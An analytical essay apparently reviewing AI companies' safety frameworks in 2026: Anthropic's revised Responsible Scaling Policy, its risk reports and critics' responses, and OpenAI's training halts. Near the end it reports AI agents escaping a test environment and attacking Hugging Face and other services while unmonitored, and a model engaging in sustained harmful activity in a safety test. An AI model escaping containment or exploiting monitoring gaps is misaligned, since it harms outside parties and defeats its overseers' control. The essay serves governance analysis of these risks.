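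Karnofsky gives the example of ASL-3, which Anthropic applied as a precaution. Nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that he had been wrong in 2023 to imagine a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince the world.

This explains well why a threshold might fail to persuade governments, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to withdraw its commitment to pause. In May 2025 the company had dealt with ambiguity by applying the safeguards before it was sure they were needed. It could have applied the same rule to later thresholds, but those safeguards would have been far more expensive.

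Some of the safeguards may have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic gives level 5 security as an example, citing RAND's judgement. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

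Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund, who preferred an open withdrawal, had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had moved slowly and that the US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Williams and Freund answer that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it, and that its efforts seemed weaker than its own argument required. The new policy does little to meet this criticism, because it requires Anthropic to report on its advocacy only when the company relies on comparisons with rivals to justify a high risk.

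Karnofsky's main argument was that rigid rules were doing damage inside the company. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down alone, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before that happened.

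Karnofsky also thought the rules had led Anthropic to put effort into the wrong work. To meet ASL-3, the company concentrated on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worried that it had neglected dull, general security improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the data limits.

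This helps explain Anthropic's decision to exclude many insiders from the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. Greenblatt had suspected that the company's security met the new wording but not the old. Karnofsky does not confirm this, but he suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old standard under its more demanding reading.

Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about incentives, but they think Anthropic could have made more promises it was able to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Those promises would have placed little burden on the company and not required a pause.

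Removing the consequences of an honest answer also reduces its effect. A finding that a model was dangerous could stop its release under the old policy, but under the new one it goes into a report. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff to meet the Roadmap's goals. He points out that Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks improved mainly because everyone knew it was a public goal with the leadership's support. That is a fair reading of ASL-3, but the company could reach that goal, and nobody had to choose between reaching it and releasing the product.

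Anthropic at least withdrew the commitment early. Karnofsky had argued for this since February 2025, and he thought that abandoning the commitment at the last possible moment would send a worse signal to other developers. Critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still thought the company had broken its word.

### Would pausing alone reduce the risk?

Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

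Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which company leads in AI. If a careful developer continues, it has a 60% chance of leading, and the risk is 1% if it leads. If a rival leads, the risk is 3%. If the careful developer pauses to finish its safeguards, the risk if it leads falls to 0.2%, but its chance of leading falls to 30%. If its rivals pause too, the risk is 0.2% whoever leads.

| Choice | Calculation | Total risk |
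|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% | 1.8% |
| Pause alone | 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 3% | 2.16% |
| Pause, and rivals match it | 0.2% whoever leads | 0.2% |

In this example, pausing alone makes the world more dangerous, even though it makes the careful developer's own model five times safer. But the developer doesn't know in advance whether its rivals will pause too. If the chance that they will is *p*, the expected risk from pausing is *p* × 0.2% + (1 − *p*) × 2.16%. This is lower than the 1.8% risk from continuing when *p* is greater than 0.36 ÷ 1.96, or about 18%. The developer should pause if it thinks the chance that its rivals will follow is higher than that.

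The case against pausing alone depends on several of these numbers, and modest changes can reverse it even if nobody follows:

- **The rivals' risk.** If it is below 1.8% instead of 3%, pausing alone is safer.
- **The developer's own risk if it continues.** If it is above 1.6% instead of 1%, pausing alone is safer.
- **The lead it loses.** If pausing leaves it with at least a 43% chance of leading instead of 30%, pausing alone is safer.

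How much of its lead a company loses probably depends on how long it pauses. A company that stops for six weeks to finish a known security project may lose very little. Karnofsky was mainly worried about a pause that could last for years while the company waited for defences against states, and the argument is much stronger in that case.

Other changes favour continuing. If rivals respond to the pause by becoming only somewhat more careful, so that the risk falls to 1% instead of 0.2%, the chance of a match has to exceed 31%. If the rivals are reckless and pose a 10% risk, the chance has to exceed about 36%.

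The example also assumes that only the leader's model can cause a catastrophe. This might be roughly right if the main danger is that the first extremely powerful system escapes human control, or if the leader can use its system to protect everyone else. It is wrong for biological weapons, because an attacker can use any sufficiently capable model with weak protections. Suppose the careful developer's model and a rival's model pose separate risks of 1% and 3%. The total risk is about 4% if the developer continues and about 3.2% if it pauses, so pausing is safer even if no rival follows. Anthropic's argument therefore fits the automated research threshold better than the weapons thresholds, although version 3.0 applies it to both.

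A developer also has to estimate these risks itself. If two companies each believe that their own model carries a 1% risk and the other's carries 3%, both will conclude that they should keep going, even though at least one of them must be wrong about who is more careful. Campos made the same objection to the competitor exception in 2023.

The chance that others will follow a pause is the hardest number to estimate. Karnofsky thought it was low in early 2026, because some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. With the evidence still ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to make it easier for its competitors to raise money and recruit. He also argued that a company's call for a general slowdown is more credible and has more influence when the company is in the lead. Williams and Freund do not think a risk report can replace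 the signal a pause sends, because a company that publishes a finding of unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway is unlikely to get the same reaction.

Karnofsky could imagine future circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and had written a private document about them, but he had little confidence that anyone could define them well enough to commit to them. The calculation partly supports his doubt, since the right choice changes with the evidence, the length of the pause and the position of competitors. It does not support his broader forecast that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI stopped part of its training that August, and Anthropic had its own delay in November.

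### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic made its freedom to pause explicit within six weeks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or release to make its models safer even where the commitments about competitors did not apply. Anthropic said this only clarified what had already been true under version 3.0. The sentence creates no obligation, but it makes it harder for someone inside the company to argue that the policy had already settled the matter against pausing.

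Version 3.1 also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research. Compressing two years of progress into one could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the speed of improvement, which is harder to reach because doubling research work does not necessarily double progress. If more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in the same time. A model could also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

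On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This was an improvement because a review could now take place without the agreement of Anthropic's management and before a model reached the automated research threshold.

Version 3.3, effective 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, given in full in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to such weapons. The test is whether a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top PhD programmes could use the model to design and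 deploy a weapon without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

The new threshold is lower in that it covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, not only much worse ones. But it is also higher, because a model that makes a team far more effective without replacing the specialist no longer crosses it. The new definition is more concrete, and it compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later models do not raise the baseline. It probably describes the danger better, but it sets no warning level for models that already help a great deal.

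Version 3.4, effective 8 July, tightened the definition of automated research again by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that earlier pace was 10 points a year on some scale. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the pace would be 5 without AI's help but stays at 10 with it. This would probably have met the April definition, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI. Under the July definition, progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not show.

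That explanation of the threshold's purpose is reasonable, but a model that contributes half of all progress is already very powerful, and acceleration could start quickly if the other sources of progress recovered. The definition also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay take effect and when external review becomes compulsory, so each time Anthropic makes the threshold harder to cross, it postpones these obligations.

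Version 3.4 made a smaller change to which employees see the complete risk reports. In February, Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. It now had to show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance would get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

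### What the risk reports found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that the social benefits of its work justified these risks. The summary gives the ratings in words, so Campos's objection to terms without numbers still applies.

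For each threat, Anthropic estimated how much risk its models added to the risk from other developers' models. It also estimated how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. The second estimate is useful because a company can't lower it by pointing to a reckless competitor.

METR reviewed the section on automated research, although the policy did not yet require an external review. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its imprecise questions and their framing. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Under the policy, such criticism has no automatic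 effect on what Anthropic trains or releases.

On 7 April, five days after version 3.1 took effect, Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party digest of the system card, the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, and Anthropic responded with filters, access controls and security measures.

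The RSP's promises to delay almost certainly did not require this restriction, because they apply only to models past the automated research threshold, and even Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, was still well below the level of Anthropic's engineers. The known-weapons threshold did not require it either, since Anthropic could release models above that threshold with ASL-3 protections, as it had done with Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore held back a model without being required to, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a flexible company can still be cautious. It also means that outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

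Mythos 5 came closer to the higher weapons threshold, which concerns new weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a generally available model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not yet cross it. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding would have been harder to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the February wording, which covered models that could significantly help such attackers, although that wording also required much greater damage.

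The verdict mattered less in practice than it would have in 2025. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reported that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and new weapons, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. The article argued that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases developers towards concluding that a threshold has not been crossed, and proposed intermediate warning levels. These would especially help with the May threshold, because a developer could add safeguards as a model became more useful to weapons experts, without first deciding whether the model could replace one.

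A later assessment had a similar weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold for new weapons. But it found that the conclusion relied too heavily on a few experts' subjective judgement, and that one automated test might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

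Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. It raised its assessment of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the report's description of Model 2 as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The reports need to cover internal models like this one because a system card published only at release would never have mentioned it.

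The most awkward disclosure in Anthropic's August report was that its biological-weapons filters, a safeguard it had promised to keep, had not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. This did not necessarily violate the RSP, which since 2024 had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some safeguards for sufficiently trusted users. But the gap lasted eleven months under a standard that Anthropic regarded as its main success, and it was still open when the company published its February report.

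The risk report had no chapter on cyberattacks because the RSP has no threshold for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, argued that cyberattacks nevertheless accounted for more of the report's changes than anything else. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access switched on, Mythos 5 had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity. The commentary also noted that Anthropic had become less confident in its low rating for automated research because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure.

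The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have used a power it gained in April to request an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so and urged it to request one next time.

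## What critics inferred from Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's critics and defenders agreed that the company had dropped its promise to pause, but disagreed about what to infer from it. Some accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, while others said the promise had never bound it. Some thought the new policy was weaker than the old one, and some concluded that nobody should rely on the company's later promises. Each charge needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one without the rest.

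### What people thought Anthropic had promised

In TIME's February 2026 report, which Zvi quotes, Billy Perrigo wrote that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger" that would stop training at a given threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, understood it similarly. She said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

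These short accounts leave out the exceptions for reckless rivals. But people who followed Anthropic closely had the same impression, and some of them got it from the company's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He said employees also told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't.

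Habryka also pointed to a public conversation from 2023, which outsiders can check, unlike the private ones. A commenter had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the commenter obviously hadn't read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, since the complaint was about clarity, but someone who asks when a company would pause presumably wants to know whether it would actually do so.

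The best evidence comes from Drake Thomas, who supported the revision and, as an Anthropic employee, had little reason to invent criticism of the company. Thomas thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he agreed that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the new policy did. He thought this showed poor judgement and counted himself among the employees who had acted poorly.

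### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

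Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. If he had seen future changes that way, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming it was either bad or fine.

Anthropic did have the right to revise its policy, and it used that right before any model had clearly forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its rules. But the 2023 policy had led readers to expect mostly small changes except in an extreme emergency. Later versions added the competitor clause to that exception.

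In February 2026, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy rather than either exception. In version 3.0, it described a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, and wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company also described the old policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the defence that everyone should have seen the commitment as conditional.

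Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, though it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. It had encouraged people to rely on the commitment, then withdrew it in circumstances that the policy's first version gave them little reason to expect.

This doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. He thought the company was right to drop it but should still answer for having made the promise. Zvi wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had said it would. But if a good reason completely excused breaking a promise, the promise would add very little, because a company can nearly always find a reason.

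How serious the charge is also depends on who relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and advocate voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

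Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, although he thought talk of not advancing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, because the commitments were supposed to make similar rules easier to pass into law. He would not discuss fundraising. Recruitment is therefore the best-supported example of reliance, and it matters because someone who joins a company relying on a promise can't easily get back the years they spend there.

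### Was the policy ever binding?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, said he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Habryka had set up a prediction market on Hubinger's forecast that Anthropic's commitments might well force it to pause at some point. By April 2026 the market probability of a pause was near zero, even though AI had advanced quickly and Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

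Thomas gave a more detailed reason for doubt. He argued that none of the versions made very clear what a "commitment" was, or how to interpret one in a document that Anthropic expected to amend. He said the early versions had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through", including some that could determine whether the company had to act.

Karnofsky's account contains evidence against the critics' inference. He rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, because the revision process had been long and laborious. He had also felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, which people don't usually feel if they expect to ignore a rule.

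Anthropic had also built the ASL-3 safeguards, so the old policy seems to have bound the company up to a point. It could make Anthropic move engineers to security and block some legitimate questions, but probably not accept a pause that might last for years. As such a pause came closer, there was pressure first on the people judging the models and then on the policy.

Critics can consistently accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise that never bound it, because someone who borrows money without ever intending to repay it still breaks a promise by keeping the money. The philosopher Robert Long thought part of the dispute was about the word "commitment". He agreed with Habryka that anyone who had used the word for these policies should either have fought the change or admitted to breaking a commitment.

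### Is the new policy weaker?

The new policy is clearly weaker for a company whose safeguards are late, because it rarely requires a pause. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. They were rather negative about the revision at first, then became more positive after studying the new risk reports and safety goals.

Chris Painter of METR, whom TIME interviewed, also had a mixed view. He saw the change as a sign that Anthropic needed to go into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He liked the emphasis on publishing risks and safety goals, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

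Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, defended the revision as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would achieve the most in a political environment worse than the company had expected. He said the new commitments still had "some heft", especially those that let outsiders check Anthropic's account of the risks. Habryka replied that a company can't experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment it might swap for another isn't firm.

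How much the public lost from the revision therefore depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have paused, the public lost a strong protection in exchange for better information, but if it would have rewritten the rule at the last minute, the public lost little and gained the reports. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they were less worried than some critics. But if the old rule had a one-in-five chance of stopping a seriously dangerous model, removing it would still be a real loss.

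Publishing more information also helps only if people read it critically. Thomas expected too little discussion of whether the new policy was any good, and asked critics to challenge its methods and vague goals. Zvi replied that statements are much harder to criticise productively if they are not commitments. In his follow-up post on the details, he wrote that he would normally have paid closer attention to the exact wording, but that the new policy was designed for flexibility. If other critics react the same way, Anthropic will get less of the scrutiny that was supposed to replace the pause.

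### Can anyone rely on the next promise?

Some critics saw the revision as part of a pattern of abandoned commitments. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. By his account, after Anthropic abandoned that idea, the RSP became the argument for trusting the company, and it did not hold either. Zvi had the same impression of the earlier commitment, and thought Anthropic must have known that people were making major decisions because of it. Yudkowsky extended the criticism to AI companies in general, saying they back out of safety promises when keeping them would require a significant sacrifice, and that he could recall only one exception.

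Thomas conceded that Anthropic's record looked "quite bad" if people counted everything its supporters believed it had permanently promised. He concluded more narrowly that Anthropic follows its published policies while they are in force and deserves loud criticism when it doesn't. On this view, outsiders can expect Anthropic to follow its current policies but can't assume those policies will last. That is probably the best defence available to the company, but it offers little reassurance about a safeguard that will only matter in two years.

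Zvi and Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" for things it could change, and to say "intending" instead. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", which Zvi rejected. The weaker word might lose Anthropic some credit, but its staff and the public would better understand what they were relying on.

The company's conduct since February gives some evidence, though little of it involves a promise that required much sacrifice. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its Roadmap goal for finding jailbreaks internally on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so this was an achievement. But the company judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a model.

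Anthropic's handling of a reporting deadline in the new policy was less reassuring. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that staff had begun using an early version on 24 February. It published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April, and judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models".

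Anthropic could argue that a very low risk was not significant, or that it decided the question later than 24 February. The policy set no deadline for that decision, so outsiders can't establish a violation, but they also can't count the episode as a kept promise.

Zvi credited Anthropic with standing up for what it believed in during a confrontation with the US Department of War. He had more hope for a stand a company takes now than for one it promises to take later. He predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of the safeguards available, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), but it is too early to tell whether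 the pause will be long and costly enough to meet Zvi's condition.

Critics' reactions also affect what other companies learn from the case. One reader of Zvi's post objected that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they had punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the whole idea of safety. If so, a company might conclude that it is better never to promise anything. Zvi answered a similar complaint from Karnofsky by saying that public anger was the enforcement mechanism, because breaking the commitments carried no other penalty.

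The two points are compatible if critics punish an open withdrawal less than a hidden breach. Zvi did this when he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but still held it responsible for the broken promise. He thought breaking a commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or, especially, changing the policy just before a release. This seems right, since an early announcement at least gives employees and governments time to respond.

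### How far a revision should change a reader's mind

A framework "binds" a developer if the developer would obey it even at great expense. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a framework binds its developer, and the developer then drops the framework's pause clause before any model triggers it. The reader thinks there was a 20% chance of this happening if the framework was binding and a 70% chance if it wasn't.

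The reader updates by multiplying each starting belief by the probability of what happened if that belief were true. The binding case gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the non-binding case gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Confidence that the framework was binding falls from 60% to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.28), or 30%. The revision is strong evidence but not proof, because a company that takes its rules seriously will sometimes change them too.

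The answer depends heavily on whether the old thresholds were badly drawn. If they were, a company that intended to obey them had a strong reason to fix them first, while one that intended to ignore them could have left them alone. The reader might then raise the probability of a revision to 0.6 for a binding framework and 0.8 for a non-binding one, and confidence that the framework was binding falls only to 53%. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the thresholds were badly drawn, whether or not the framework was binding, the average probabilities are 0.4 and 0.75 and confidence falls to 44%.

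| What the reader sees | Probability if binding | Probability if not | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause clause dropped early, thresholds sound | 0.2 | 0.7 | 60% | 30% |
| Pause clause dropped early, even chance that thresholds were bad | 0.4 | 0.75 | 60% | 44% |
| Pause clause dropped early, thresholds certainly bad | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% | 53% |
| Company later keeps an easy promise | 0.95 | 0.85 | 30% | 32% |
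| Company later delays a finished model for months | 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | 77% |

The last two rows start from the 30% confidence that remains after the clause is gone. Keeping an easy promise barely changes the reader's mind, because almost any company would keep it. Even if each easy promise counted as separate evidence, the company would have to keep twelve of them to bring confidence back to 60%, while one expensive delay would be enough. The delay is good evidence only if the company held the model back to meet its safety rules. A delay would be likely anyway if the model wasn't ready or the company had too few chips to serve it.

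The same reasoning applies to ASL-3. Anthropic met that standard without postponing a release, which is only weak evidence that it would have paused.

Karnofsky's explanation of the bad incentives makes it more plausible that Anthropic's thresholds were badly drawn. But he also wrote that it would have been a bad idea for Anthropic to pause unilaterally to meet the higher security standards. A reader who believes both statements should worry less about the company's motives for revising and be more confident that it would not have paused for long. Direct testimony like this is more useful than any inference from the revision alone.

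### Five tests for a revision

Outsiders rarely have such candid testimony when a company changes its framework, but they can look for signs that would be more common in an honest correction than in an attempt to escape a rule.

| Test | Suggests a correction | Suggests an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model is close to needing the looser rule | A model that needs the looser rule is about to arrive |
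| Approval | Someone independent of the company's revenue could have refused | Only the managers responsible for the product decided |
| Standard | The new safeguard stops the same threats | The company has to stop fewer threats or prove less |
| Reasons and dissent | The company publishes what it learned and who objected | The company gives general reasons it could have given years earlier |
| Replacement | Outsiders can check the new rule, and it can still delay a model | The company can drop the new goals without consequences |

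The timing of a revision is often the most revealing evidence of whether a framework is binding. If a company loosens a rule days before releasing a model that would have broken it, a reader might put the probability of that change at 0.05 under a binding framework and 0.5 under a non-binding one. A reader who had been 60% confident that the framework was binding would then be 13% confident. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it had to meet that standard, so the timing counts heavily against its framework being binding.

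Version 3.0 does better, because Karnofsky had argued for the change for a year. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of it in January 2025 and had seen near-final drafts for at least three months. But the new policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. This could be a coincidence, and the old rules might not have stopped that use. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, so the lower research threshold would mainly have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks from misalignment.

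The requirements of the higher research threshold would have been harder to meet, because most people understood them to include protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the equivalent threshold in the new policy, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Under the old policy, that doubt would have counted against the model. The revision therefore came early compared with the one in May 2025, but perhaps not as early as its supporters suggested.

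Anthropic's rules require the board to approve changes after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Managers therefore can't make changes alone, but nobody outside the company's own governance can block them. Zvi said he had confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently". A board can still reject a rewrite just before publication after a year of work, but doing so would disrupt plans that much of the company had already made.

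The standard has to include the burden of proof as well as the list of safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections, so its models did not become less safe on the day of the change. But it fails the standard for future models, because it no longer promises to defend against the same attackers or to hold a model back when it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

Anthropic does well at publishing its reasons. Karnofsky's long post included several arguments against his own position, and Thomas publicly criticised the company's past conduct. But the changelog in Anthropic's policy describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. It doesn't record whether any directors, trustees or senior safety staff objected. A short statement of the main objections, without names if necessary, would help outsiders tell whether the company had seriously considered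 keeping the promise.

Earlier notice would have helped too. For at least three months, staff could read drafts that omitted the promise to pause, while the published policy still contained it. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there had been no single moment. That is believable, but a company can still publish a draft once it seriously expects to drop a major commitment.

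The replacement is the part of the revision that Anthropic could most easily have improved. Risk reports let outsiders examine its reasoning, but neither the reports nor the Roadmap can delay a model. Anthropic could have promised to wait up to three months for any safeguard its engineers already knew how to build. Karnofsky's objection to a pause lasting years would not apply, and outsiders could fairly test whether the company had kept its word the first time a safeguard was late.

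## July to October 2026: OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold and twice stops training

OpenAI stopped part of its most advanced training in late July 2026 and again in September, both times because of accidents during testing. Between the two stops, it found that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework had no finished safeguards for that level, so the company worked them out while it was still developing the model. It released Astra less than four weeks after first suspecting that the model was Critical.

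### What the framework required of a Critical model

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has several pages of security practices and sample safeguards for models rated High, but for Critical models it has little more than an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, so OpenAI had to write a standard and then meet it.

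The framework doesn't define "development", so the word could cover only the model that crossed the threshold, or also its successors and even the tests that OpenAI runs on that model. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the new standard or get outside approval for it. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group, although the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

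It is also unclear whether suspicion is enough to trigger the halt. One passage requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. But the instruction to halt appears in a table of thresholds, next to the description of a model that has already reached that level. A company that "cannot rule out" a Critical rating could argue that it must add the safeguards but need not halt.

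These gaps would have mattered less if OpenAI had updated the framework before it had a Critical model, as it had expected to. It had almost sixteen months to do so before it announced its suspicions about Astra.

### The first stop

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and were attacking Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

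OpenAI's response had three parts, which ended at different times. According to its 18 August statement, the company first paused inference (running a model to produce output) for frontier models in its research clusters if the work involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

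OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products.

OpenAI described the two-week pause in public only after it had ended, so outsiders could not compare the decision to resume with a condition stated in advance. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and monitor more of its work. It did give a condition for the largest run, saying that before proceeding it wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later, OpenAI itself decided that it had done enough, and its announcement of the restart named no outside body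 that had checked.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its own staff's use of models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

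This makes the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex look less like a quarrel about wording. OpenAI argued then that its safeguards against misalignment were necessary only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. The July attack shows that a company can misjudge whether its models have long-range autonomy, and the damage came from inside the company, where the disputed safeguards would have applied. The attack involved a different model, however, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about Codex.

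### What the new monitoring costs

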